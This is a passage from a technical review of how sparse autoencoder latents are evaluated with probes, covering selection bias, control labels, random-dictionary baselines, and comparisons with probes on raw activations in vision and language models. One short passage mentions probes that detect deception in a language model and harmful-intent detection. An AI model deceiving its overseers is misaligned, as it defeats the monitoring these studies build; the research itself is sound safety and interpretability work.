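Real SAE latents are zero on most images, which makes perfect matches by luck much rarer. If a latent is active on a random 1% of images, the chance that it is active on all five positives is 1 in 10 billion. But real latents don't activate at random, and the five positives may share something besides the labelled concept. If five flower photographs all happen to have blurred backgrounds, a latent for blur will look like a flower latent.

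The remedy is to choose the latent and threshold on one set of images and compute the score on another, where each of the 65 lucky latents has an expected accuracy of 0.5. The same rule applies to anything else the researcher chooses by comparing scores, including k, the penalty, the layer and the SAE. For example, someone who tests twenty SAEs and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose an SAE.

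Using separate sets for selection and testing prevents selection from inflating the score, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds the right latent. With ten positives and ten negatives, about 17 random latents will reach an accuracy of at least 0.90. The search can easily pick one of them over a flower latent with a true accuracy of 0.90, and the test score will then be near 0.5 even though the SAE has a good latent. More images in the selection set would fix this. In the collage benchmark, each search covers only about 10 to 21 latents on 2,000 collages, so selection probably inflates the score only slightly, even if the search used the scored collages.

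### Control labels

If each image's label is assigned by coin toss, a probe's accuracy on held-out images is always at chance, so this test can't show whether a good held-out score on real labels comes from memorisation. This matters when the same items appear in both training and test data. A probe on word activations may memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, then score well on new sentences because they contain the same words.

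Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random labels to measure how well a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

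They tested probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real labels (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the control labels to 80.6%. Penalties on the weights and smaller training sets could also make probes more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not do so reliably.

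Control labels must follow any structure a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed when a researcher transplants them. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

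### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but reject this one. They point out that no probe can do better on the control task than a lookup table that returns the training label for words seen in training and guesses the most common label for all others. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one control label.

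*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for changing the representation rather than the labels. Its "control function" replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a vector for the word without its context, and the baseline is how much information this simpler version provides about the real labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the change is random.

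*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on control labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own contribution. A representation that identifies each word also makes it easier to learn a random label for each word.

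The same problem affects decompositions. In the example with four classes of 16 equally common kinds, suppose we give each of the 64 kinds one of four control labels at random. If a code has a separate latent for every kind, a linear probe can score 100% on both the real and the control labels, so the code's selectivity is 0. A code with only four latents, one per class, also allows a score of 100% on the real labels. On the control labels, the probe can do no better than guess the most common label in each class, which is right about 38% of the time. This code's selectivity is therefore 62 points, even though it can't distinguish a rose from a tulip. Selectivity can be used to check whether a probe could have built its answer from memorised kinds, but ranking decompositions by it would be a mistake.

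### Counting the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In their "online" version, the labels go out in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block without using a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
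2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever more training data until Bob has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits, and it is low if the probe learns from few examples. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the labels and the probe's weights together, and it gave similar results.

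For example, consider 200 photographs in four classes and two codes with which each label ends up taking 0.3 bits. Alice sends the first 20 labels without a probe, which takes 40 bits. With one code, the probe is already good at this point, and the remaining 180 labels take 54 bits. With the other code, the next 80 labels take 1.5 bits each and only the last 100 take 0.3 bits each. The totals are 94 and 190 bits, although the final probes are equally good.

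On ELMo's first layer above its word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on the real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on the control labels. The description lengths differed far more, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the control. On the word vectors, which don't depend on context, the probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs. It would therefore be a sensible addition to full-code scores, where a probe with 16,384 weights may need many examples to find the few weights that matter.

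### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the labels and randomises the decomposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
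- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents are active stay random, while the thresholds and atoms learn.

The next table gives the average accuracy on SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks, over three training runs, for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. The SAEs have 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| SAE | Gemma layer 12, k = 1 | k = 5 | Gemma layer 19, k = 1 | k = 5 | Llama layer 16, k = 1 | k = 5 |
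|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs. The trained SAE has the highest average in every column, and its advantage was statistically significant in 21 of their 30 comparisons at k = 1.

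The frozen decoder is also a weak control, because a probe on the code doesn't use the decoder's atoms and this SAE's encoder is trained. The frozen encoder is a more relevant control because its latents respond to random directions. With the JumpReLU SAEs included, it scores 5 to 12 percentage points below the trained SAE at k = 1 and 8 to 12 points below at k = 5. Training the encoder clearly raises the score, but a large part of the score above 0.50 doesn't depend on that training.

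Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good scores of random SAEs to dictionary size, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. Some random directions happen to point partly along the difference between the classes, and they continue to do so on new examples. Selection optimism of the kind in the table of random latents can't explain the scores, because SAEBench chooses latents on its training examples and scores them on separate ones, where a latent unrelated to the class would score about 0.50.

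A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two classes form round clouds in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, with centres 8 standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centres is almost never wrong. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to this line has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Along that direction, the centres are 0.72 standard deviations apart, and a single threshold classifies 64% of examples correctly. The frozen encoder also scores 64% on layer 12, although real activations don't form round clouds and the agreement is partly luck.

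### SAEs on random networks

Researchers can also randomise the network and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They measured how well another language model could describe each latent in words and then use the description to recognise text that activates it. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

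The latents themselves still differed: in the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues didn't test accuracy on labelled classes, but their result suggests that classes that can be identified from a few specific tokens would be poor tests. For example, a latent for the token "def" could help to identify Python code even in an untrained network.

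Hewitt and Liang also found that a linear probe for parts of speech scored almost as well on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

### Which scores notice an untrained SAE

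Klotz and colleagues checked whether five measures can distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. They used CLIP activations for photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

| Measure | What it captures | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Whether latents are active on the images with a label | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Whether matched latents respond when an edit changes one attribute | Near zero | Near zero |
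| MS | How similar the images that activate a latent are | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well a predictor can relate latents to attributes | Little change on birds, a difference on everyday scenes | Little change on birds, a difference on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images that are close together in activation space stay close in the code | Higher than for trained SAEs | Lower |

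CKNNA probably rises because random projections roughly preserve distances, while training for sparsity can distort them. The metric captures a real property, but evidently not what an SAE learns.

The matching score passes this check, but its baseline still depends on the dictionary's size. For untrained SAEs, the score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents on both datasets and for both CLIP and DINOv2, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.30 and its untrained version 0.10, while a large SAE scores 0.35 and its untrained version 0.20. The large SAE has the higher raw score, but the small one gained more from training (0.20 compared with 0.15).

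The result of Klotz and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Korznikov and colleagues, but the baselines differ. Klotz and colleagues use an untrained SAE and count a latent as "on" whenever it is above zero. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are trained except for the frozen part, and the threshold of the SAEBench probe can be learned. Whether a score passes the check can also depend on the matching method. When Klotz and colleagues replaced their binary matching pursuit with a method that uses the size of the latent values, and allowed it one latent per attribute, trained SAEs scored below the untrained baseline on birds.

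### When a random dictionary scores well

A good score from a random dictionary means that the class was already easy to read in the activations. For full-code probes, this can be shown exactly. Take 768 random directions that are linearly independent, add the opposite of each, and use all 1,536 as an encoder with a cut-off at zero. For any direction w,

ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x

A probe on this code can therefore recover every coordinate of the activation and copy any linear probe on it. With enough examples, it will be at least as accurate as a linear probe on the activation, even though the encoder is untrained. A full-code score is thus weak evidence of whether an SAE's training was useful.

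Single-latent scores are more demanding, but they may not improve with additional training either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. At k = 1, probe accuracy was broadly similar across the range and sometimes higher with less data. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. So two SAEs with largely different latents can get nearly the same score.

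A trained dictionary may still have cleaner latents than a random one for classes that the test left out, even if both make "flower" readable, but the score isn't evidence for this when the random dictionary does equally well. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions with the same data and settings as any new SAE, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. For class accuracy, the first comparisons should be with the frozen encoder and a fully untrained SAE of the same size.

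## Comparing the decomposition with the original activations

Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary shows how much of a class score comes from training the SAE, but not whether the SAE preserved information about the class. Researchers who claim that it did need probe scores for the original activation, the code and the reconstruction, because preservation can only be judged by comparing what went into the SAE with what came out.

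### Making the comparison fair

The three probes should have the same classes, the same training, validation and test examples, and about the same tuning effort. Sharing the test examples also makes the comparison more precise. If two probes are each 95% accurate on separate random test sets of 2,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If they instead share one test set of that size and disagree on only 2% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.32 points.

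Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A code may have twenty times as many entries as the activation, so a penalty that suits one probe rarely suits the other. A reasonable procedure is to try the same number of settings for each probe and keep the one that performs best on the validation examples.

The choice of layer can also favour either the SAE or the original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, because the ordinary probes did best there. But a concept might have its own latent only at another layer. In the neutrino network, for example, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no final-layer latent for detector depth that passed their tests, but an SAE on the second layer had one with an AUC of 0.986.

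### What each probe can compute

The earlier algebra shows that any linear probe on the reconstruction with weights w is equivalent to a probe on the code with weights Dᵀw. Most probes on the code have no counterpart on the reconstruction, because with 16,384 latents and 768 activation coordinates, weights of the form Dᵀw span at most 768 of the 16,384 dimensions.

This result doesn't extend to k-sparse probes. Each entry of Dᵀw is the inner product of w with one atom, and few atoms are exactly perpendicular to w, so the copied probe usually puts nonzero weight on nearly every latent.

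No such rule connects either of these probes to a linear probe on the activation, because the encoder cuts off at zero. The XOR example shows that an SAE probe can learn something an ordinary probe can't. The LessWrong commenter's claim that an SAE probe can learn only some of what an ordinary probe can would hold for a linear encoder, but it doesn't hold in general.

The commenter also relied on imperfect reconstruction, but a lossy reconstruction can be easier to classify than the original. Suppose the XOR example's SAE has only its first two latents, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs both "yes" points perfectly but turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), the other "no" point, so it loses only the difference between two points with the same label. The squared error on (1, 1) is 2, yet a linear probe on the reconstruction gets every label right, compared with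 75% on the original activation.

Superposition could produce similar cases in real networks. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a linear probe can fail to detect a concept even when the concept has its own direction in the activation. Suppose three concepts have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one is present at a time, with varying strength. The third concept at strength 0.5 gives the activation (0.3, 0.4). The first and second at strength 0.7 give (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7). The point (0.3, 0.4) lies on the line between these two, so no linear probe can classify it as positive and both of them as negative. A linear probe on the latents ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can detect the third concept, because the first latent minus the second equals the smaller coordinate, which is positive only when that concept is present.

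Barin-Pacela and colleagues use known results on sparse signals to estimate how large this effect could be. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a suitable non-linear method needs about 920 activation coordinates to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, which is enough only for the non-linear method. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also warns that superposition can make a linear probe fail even when the representation is linear in its factors.

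### Reading the gaps

Together, the scores can help to locate a problem. The following accuracies are invented, for a yes-or-no class with a floor of 0.5.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Full code | Best latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | The class has its own latent |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 | Many latents share the class information |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | The encoder detects the class, but the atoms blur it |
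| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 | The encoder discards most of the class information |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | The cut-off makes the class linearly readable |

The third row could occur if the latents for roses and for red berries had nearly identical atoms. The last row is the original XOR example. If a study reports results only for the activation and the best latent, readers can't tell the second row from the fourth, although the SAE has lost the class only in the fourth.

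### Near-ties between full codes

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* compared activations with full codes on 100 classes of photographs from mini-ImageNet. For each of three image models, the researchers trained 18 SAEs that differed in design, size and number of active latents.

| Image model | Activation | Best of 18 SAEs | Worst of 18 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
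| DINOv3 | 93.08% | 92.36% | 89.80% |
| BLIP2 | 96.49% | 95.47% | 89.42% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 88.24% | 56.45% |

The best SAEs score within about 1.6 points of the original activations, but all 54 codes score below them. When accuracy is high, even a small gap can mean a large relative increase in errors. On BLIP2, the best SAE raises the error rate from 3.51% to 4.53%, a 29% increase. Two of the BLIP2 SAEs fall just short of the 90% minimum that the paper gives for that model.

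The worst CLIP result, 56.45%, comes from a BatchTopK SAE with about 10 active latents per image. The same design with 64 active latents gives the best, 88.24%. Explained variance doesn't predict the drop in accuracy well. The worst CLIP SAE explains 69% of the variance and a DINOv3 SAE with the same design and settings explains 70%, but the DINOv3 SAE's probes score 89.80%. Some of the drop may be due to the probes, since the researchers used the same penalty throughout and limited fitting to 25 iterations.

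In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced an SAE's fixed cut-off with a trainable curve, a ratio of two polynomials clipped at zero. They started from an existing ReLU SAE for Pythia-160m with 16,384 latents and trained the new version further. On SAEBench's eight groups of text-classification tasks, full-code probes averaged 93.71% for the new SAE and 93.69% for the old one, and no group differed by more than 0.3 points. The new SAE's better reconstruction therefore did not reduce full-code accuracy, but without a probe on the original activations, the results don't show how much information either SAE preserved.

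Ties like these are weak evidence about individual latents, because a probe trained on the full code can do equally well if the code is rotated or, with enough latents, if the encoder is untrained. Yin and colleagues accordingly do not claim that their SAE is more interpretable.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an SAE helps someone who already has good probes. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They applied all probes at the last token of the text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the two classes. Five competing methods used the original activation: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

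They call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each probing method as an arrow:

1. On each dataset, fit all the methods that use the activation, keep the one with the best validation AUC and record its test AUC.
2. Add the SAE probes to the options and repeat.
3. Take the difference between the two test AUCs as the benefit of having an SAE.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the second round selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test AUC because noisy validation scores sometimes lead to a worse probe being selected. Suppose the best ordinary probe has a true AUC of 0.90, an SAE probe has 0.88, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The SAE probe then scores higher on validation about 8% of the time, or on about nine of 113 datasets,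 and selecting it lowers the true AUC by 0.02 each time. The 14 selections are therefore weak evidence that SAE probes were better on all 14 datasets.

SAEs seemed more likely to help in harder conditions, where a probe on a few meaningful latents might avoid overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. The procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in these conditions, again with no average gain. They also flipped up to half of the training labels, and for eight datasets they changed the test inputs, for example by translating them. In these two cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activation, because validation examples are unreliable for choosing between probes there. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and generalised worse to the changed inputs.

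Probe scores were slightly higher for newer SAEs across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These results are strong evidence that an SAE of this kind adds little to a well-equipped set of classifiers. They are weaker evidence about whether the SAE preserves class information, because the SAE probes could use at most 128 latents. The results can't show whether the information was missing from the code or spread across more latents than the probes could use.

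### An earlier positive result and its baseline

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on machine-written examples to recognise requests for dangerous biological information, and tested them on several other sets. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling). On machine-written test sets, the latents matched or slightly beat the activation. On requests written by people, the activation was slightly better in the larger of their two models, Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents had their clearest advantage on a set translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90.

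The researchers presented this as preliminary work, and their SAEs were trained on extra biology text. Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from their results. One is that the task may be one of the few where SAEs do better. The other is that the comparison used a weak form of pooling for the activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate separately.

Max-pooling suits latents because a high value is supposed to mean that a concept is present, so the maximum indicates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the text. Activation coordinates have no such meaning. If two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), pooling gives (1, 1), which may represent something that neither token contains.

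Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read. For a text with token activations x₁, …, x_T, it computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v does the work of an ordinary probe. They tested it on a random selection of 60 datasets:

| SAE probe reads | Competing probes read | SAE probes win |
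|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation | Last token or learned pooling, chosen on validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAEs' apparent ninefold improvement from max-pooling disappears once the baselines can also use the whole text. The percentages represent small numbers of wins. The only total up to 60 that fits all three is 46, which would mean one, nine and four wins, so some datasets probably dropped out. Whatever the exact figures, the baselines need access to the same text for a fair comparison, but the difference between nine wins and four is too small to measure the size of the effect well.

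Bricken and colleagues also probed the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A classifier on the residual alone did about as well as one on the latents or the activation. They suggest that this happens because a penalty on latent values tends to make them too small. If every latent is 10% below its correct value, the residual contains a copy of the activation at a tenth of its size (apart from the constant offset), and a probe with weights ten times as large can classify from that copy. A high score on the residual therefore doesn't prove that the SAE missed the concept.

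### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE probes are more robust to new kinds of input. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognise requests with harmful intent, including disguised ones. Their second test set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and used different disguises. The team expected a probe on a few latents to depend only on the most relevant concepts, and so to transfer better than a dense probe, which reads the whole activation.

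The dense probe was nearly perfect on both test sets, and the best single latent did worse. Training the SAE further on chat conversations narrowed the gap considerably, sometimes almost closing it, but did not eliminate it. Probes that used five or more latents were almost as good as the dense probe on familiar data. On the new data they lost more accuracy than the dense probe, although the team had expected them to lose less.

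The SAEs did help the team clean the data, because their latents could be used to find irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This probably helped the dense probe too, so the final scores may understate what the SAEs contributed.

In the same study, probes on the reconstruction were generally only slightly worse than probes on the original activation. By the algebra above, some probe on the full code must do at least as well as the reconstruction probe. The code therefore kept most of the information that the dense probe used, and single latents must be weak mainly because of how the code distributes that information across latents.

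### What the gap shows

Marks and Neel Nanda, one of the researchers and the leader of the DeepMind team, disagreed about these experiments on LessWrong. Nanda criticises SAEs because of the size of the gap, and would have accepted a slightly worse score. He says the failure could be because harmful intent isn't a basic concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Marks thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs.

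A simple model supports Marks's point that even a perfect decomposition may not help sparse probes. Suppose a class depends on 100 independent cues, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each. On each cue, the average values for the two classes are 0.4 standard deviations apart. With normally distributed values and equally common classes, the best probes would have these accuracies:

| Latents the probe may read | Accuracy |
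|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 100 | 98% |

The gap between 5 latents and 100 is large even though the SAE has found every cue. If harmful intent is a mixture of this kind, the mistake is expecting a few latents to express it. But an SAE could also produce this gap by splitting or absorbing a concept that has a single direction in the activation, in which case Nanda's criticism would be right. The difference in transfer doesn't show which happened, because a dense probe could transfer well either by finding one stable direction or by averaging many cues.

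Nanda allows for the first possibility, since he includes the case in which harmful intent isn't a basic concept. The two researchers therefore disagree less about what the scores mean than about what SAEs are for. The gap counts against SAEs if they are meant to provide a convenient latent for any concept people care about. If they are meant to describe the model's own concepts, it counts against them only when there is independent evidence that the concept is one of the model's own. Smith and colleagues say they have become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on new kinds of data. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

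Marks proposes a different test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe can use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks with changed inputs, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the inputs, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses.

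### Later results

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares activations and SAE latents from Gemma-2-27B for detecting deception. The activations score slightly higher overall, but the latents improve some probes in a setting where deception overlaps with other safety-related signals.

The best-known practical success is a system that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes classifiers that were trained on artificial messages, for privacy reasons, and tested on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on the activation, including those with learned attention, and Rakuten put them into use. They did as well as a smaller language model trained for the task when only exact matches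 counted, but found less than it did when partial matches also counted.

Goodfire, an interpretability company reporting on its own product, was surprised that the SAE probes outperformed probes on the activation. It suggests several reasons, including a larger difference between training and real data, an SAE with fewer latents relative to the activation's size, and the presence of Japanese text. It also classified each token separately, while the earlier studies classified whole texts. On English-only data, however, the activation probes did better.

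The type of classifier may matter as well. Goodfire used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, for the SAE probe. Each split in a standard decision tree compares one input with a threshold, so trees benefit when single inputs track the class. Logistic regression can combine inputs freely, so it depends less on this. Bricken and colleagues had also found that decision trees did better on latents than on activations, though logistic regression beat the trees. Goodfire's main activation probe used boosted trees, and Goodfire also tried a random forest on activations, so its result shows that latents have an advantage over activations with tree-based classifiers, but not that a linear probe on latents would beat a linear probe on activations.

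Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that better decompositions could achieve more. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, which, like ConSDL, searches for each input's code separately. On artificial data, SAEs failed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. Searching with the SAE's own atoms did not fix this, but searching with the true atoms gave nearly perfect results, so the failure came mainly from the atoms the SAE had learned.

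On SAEBench's classification tasks, sparse coding with learned atoms was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the original activations for Pythia-70M, and it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. A gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes may therefore reflect how current SAEs learn their atoms, and need not apply to every sparse decomposition.

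## Choosing the classes and their examples

A probe's score depends on which classes the researcher chose and which images or texts represent them, whether the probe reads one latent, a whole code or the original activation. The same decomposition can score very well on one set of classes and poorly on another, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the concepts the labels name.

### Coarse and fine classes

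Telling flowers from gems is a coarse distinction, and a code can support it while keeping very little of the image. Telling roses from tulips takes more. Consider three invented decompositions. One has latents for "flower" and "gem", another has these two and a latent for "red", and the last has a separate latent for every kind of flower and gem. With equal numbers of each class, a full-code probe would have these accuracies:

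| Task | Flower, gem | Flower, gem, red | One latent per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower or gem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red rose or yellow tulip | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rose or tulip, half of each red and half yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three decompositions tie on the coarse task. The decomposition with only two latents fails the red-and-yellow task, but the "red" latent solves it without representing either flower. A decomposition has to distinguish the flowers themselves only when the examples include both flowers in both colours. Four broad classes can show at most 2 bits of preserved information, so even a perfect score on them can't support a claim about species.

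The collage benchmark of Fel and colleagues uses fine-grained classes. Each set contains objects from only one category, so none of its scores measure whether a decomposition separates gems from flowers.

Real decompositions differ in their level of detail. Choi and colleagues found an atom for beer-related objects in a ReLU SAE trained on CLIP. Their ConSDL dictionary had five atoms with similar directions, which responded to narrower features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. In a test of the best latent, the SAE would probably score higher if the only label were "beer", and ConSDL would probably score higher if each narrower feature had its own label.

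### Classes that are too easy or too hard

When every method recognises a class almost perfectly, a ceiling effect hides the advantage of a better decomposition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared probes on activations, TopK SAEs and sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B. All three scored between 99.50% and 99.94% at recognising the language of a parliamentary text. On a set of Amazon reviews, sparse coding scored 91.89% and the SAE 89.65%. Averaging the easy task with harder ones understates how much the methods differ on the harder ones.

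Whether a class is at the ceiling depends on the probe. A full-code probe may identify French perfectly even if no single latent does, so an easy class can still be useful for single-latent scores.

Very hard classes have the opposite problem. On one set of true-or-false common-sense questions, Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression on the original activations reached an AUC of only 0.695. A low SAE score on such a task is weak evidence of a flaw in the SAE, since the class was already hard to read from the original activations. Researchers can avoid both problems by first running the activation probe on validation data and choosing classes where it scores well above the floor but still makes mistakes.

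### Overlapping and missing labels

A photograph of a garden may show both a landscape and flowers, but many datasets give each image only one label. Suppose four classes are equally common and 30% of the images labelled "landscape" contain flowers. A latent that detects every flower perfectly then has an accuracy of 0.925 and a precision of 0.77, because the landscape images with flowers count as false positives. A latent that responds only to close-ups of flowers might score 1 on both, although it misses every flower in a garden.

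One way to handle images that fit more than one class is to label every image for every class and fit a separate yes-or-no probe for each class. A single probe that divides probability among the classes can't give both "flower" and "landscape" a high probability. Removing the ambiguous images takes less work, but it makes the test easier and its images less like ordinary photographs.

The score doesn't reflect errors on concepts missing from the list. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts would look like a clean cat detector on a test set of animals, flowers, landscapes and gems, because the set contains no cars. If cars were as common as cats in actual use, about half of its activations would be false alarms. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a related 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that neurons in BERT could seem interpretable merely because researchers had looked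 at a single dataset. Adding a large random sample of other images as negatives would expose many latents that also respond to unlisted concepts.

Latents for unlisted concepts also get no credit. In a dictionary for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found latents that activate on the shadows of dogs, on the edges of petals, and on barbers but not their customers. Few label lists include any of these concepts, and if a latent matches no listed class, that is no evidence that it is meaningless.

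### Colour, background and texture

A shortcut cue is a property that goes with the label in a dataset without being the concept that the label names. Flower photographs often have green backgrounds, for instance, while gem photographs often have plain ones. Suppose a test set has the following 200 images:

| | Green background | Plain background |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 90 | 10 |
| Gems | 10 | 90 |

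A latent for green backgrounds classifies 90% of these images correctly. A latent for petals is right 85% of the time on any background, so a search for the best "flower" latent would choose the green one. With 50 images in each of the four cells, the green latent's accuracy drops to 50%, while the petal latent's stays at 85%. Scoring each cell separately would have exposed the problem even in the unbalanced set, because the green latent misclassifies every flower with a plain background.

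Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the image benchmark Waterbirds around this kind of cue. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds in the training data appear over water and most landbirds over land. The test data also contain many birds on the opposite background. Classifiers trained in the usual way do well on average but much worse on waterbirds over land, which suggests they rely partly on the background.

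Texture can mislead in the same way. If all the animals were mammals, a latent for fur would separate them from flowers, gems and landscapes, but it would miss frogs and respond to fur coats. Colour is harder to control for because it is sometimes part of the concept. Rubies are red, so a researcher can't balance their colour the way they would balance the background. But if rubies are the only red gems on the list, a latent for "red" will pass as a ruby latent. Adding garnets, which are also often red, makes the test more informative.

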